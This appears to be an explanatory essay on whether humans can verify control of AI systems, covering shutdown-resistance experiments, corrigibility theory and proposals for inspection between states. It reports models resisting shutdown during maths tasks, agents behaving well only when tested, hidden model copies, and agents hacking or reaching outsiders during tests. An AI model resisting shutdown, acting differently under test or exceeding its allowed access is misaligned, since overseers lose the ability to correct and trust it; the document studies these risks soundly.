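Other researchers have tested whether a model cooperates with its own shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive of these experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script that shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, they counted this as resistance.

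The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the researchers made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

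Thorstad does not find the initial figures surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also cites a reply by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen and found that the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

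Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody would be able to shut it down. He points out that nothing in the experiment could have caused significant harm, that it is one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the results.

However, the effect of the wording matters to anyone checking human control, because an operator in an emergency will not have tried several versions of the instruction to see which one works. The practical answer is an off switch that the model cannot affect and that works without its cooperation. AISI terminated its agents' runs rather than asking them to stop. This works as long as people control the computers on which a model runs. If a model had copied itself somewhere else, its cooperation would matter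 a great deal, and I. J. Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" would apply.

### Would a more capable system accept correction?

Being able to stop an AI system is only one part of being able to correct it. In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a wider standard called corrigibility, which Thorstad summarises. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. The shutdown experiments tested only whether models let people turn them off. Governments that want AI to "always" remain under human control are also asking that people still be able to correct a system after each change to it, which nobody can test in one session.

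In theoretical work on how more capable systems might behave, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. He assumed that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down. Most agents with work to do would probably have that preference.

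The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the agent does not care about tampering, since designers could try to build one that does. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. He objects similarly to the informal argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, because a system may have several goals, and one of them could be respect for what people want. Designers can therefore use the theorem as a warning about one kind of agent, but an inspector could not use it to predict how a particular model will behave.

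Tests also do not settle whether people will control a more capable system. That system does not exist yet, and its predecessor may behave differently once it detects a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but notes that stopping the agents in the Hugging Face incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

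Inspectors could still watch for warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, grades loss of control by severity. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options remain for containing the harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it is right, smaller failures should come first, and people would have time to act on them.

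Checking whether humans control an AI system depends on somebody seeing its smaller failures. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents. But an agent may behave well in a locked environment only because it has no opportunity to misbehave, so its behavior there is poor evidence of how it would behave outside.

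An inspector today could honestly certify that one version of a model, in one configuration, passed a particular set of tests, but nobody could certify that it will "always" remain under human control. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions. Casper and Mindermann still list assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

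### Checking between states

AISI ran the tests itself, had every record, and was trusted enough by the developers that they let it switch off their filters. A rival government acting as inspector would have none of these advantages. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for research on how states could check each other's claims. The American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons is difficult to verify even though it concerns a single decision.

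Nine days after AISI's disclosure, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University published a proposal for "verifiable safety."

- **Replicable tests.** Before release, third parties test a model's most worrying capabilities, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. Others can repeat the tests and compare results.
- **Tamper-evident records.** After release, the system logs which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. In a typical log of this kind, each entry carries a code calculated from the entries before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also breaks the codes that follow.
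- **Cryptographic proofs.** A company proves to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. It might show, for example, that the model now serving customers is the one the testers examined.

Dong adds that mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether code written by a model does what the model claims. This would not check the model itself.

Dong wants independent checks because neither Beijing nor Washington can accept the other's word. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, and a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong mostly criticizes the United States, arguing that terms such as "safety case" have become tools of industrial policy there. But the complaint about unverified pledges also applies to China, since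 Xi has asked for human control several times without proposing any way to check it.

The records would help most in checking the claim that a system stays within its task. But a tamper-evident log can show only that nobody altered its contents, not that it is complete. A company could keep perfect records of one copy of a model and run another copy with no records. Dong also does not propose a shutdown drill, although foreign observers could watch one without learning anything about the model's weights.

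Dong cites Cold War arms control as a precedent. It shows that rivals can check on each other without mutual trust, but it is a poor guide to how to check AI systems, as Dong partly concedes, because models are opaque, change rapidly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

Even a full copy of an AI model would not let an inspector establish whether the model would accept correction, because nobody can reliably read this from the billions of numbers that make it up. In arms control, by contrast, full access would settle many questions, such as whether a silo contains a missile.

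A developer may update an AI model several times in a few months, whereas a missile usually stays the same over that period. Each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so Dong thinks that verification must be continuous and that a one-off certificate would not be enough.

The most serious difference between inspecting weapons and inspecting AI is that an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Arms inspectors expect that a state may cheat, but the missile does nothing to mislead them. A government and an AI company could cooperate fully and still pass on a false result, because the model behaved well only for the test. Inspectors would have to guard against deception by both the state and the system.

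A model can also be copied secretly, and a hidden copy gives off no signal like the seismic waves that allowed Cold War monitoring stations to detect undeclared underground nuclear explosions. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether its computers are training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions.

States could nevertheless start with modest checks. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign scientists can already repeat each other's tests on those models without asking permission. Government institutes have also run joint tests of AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored. Starting with methods is sensible because two governments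 are more likely to accept a bad result if they have already agreed on how to test.

Any joint inspectorate would also need a safe place to run its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after AISI's disclosure, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". The agents in AISI's test reached outsiders, but a friendly government was running that test. If American inspectors were testing a Chinese model and it broke into a hospital's computers in Shanghai, the Chinese government might well mistake the test for an attack.
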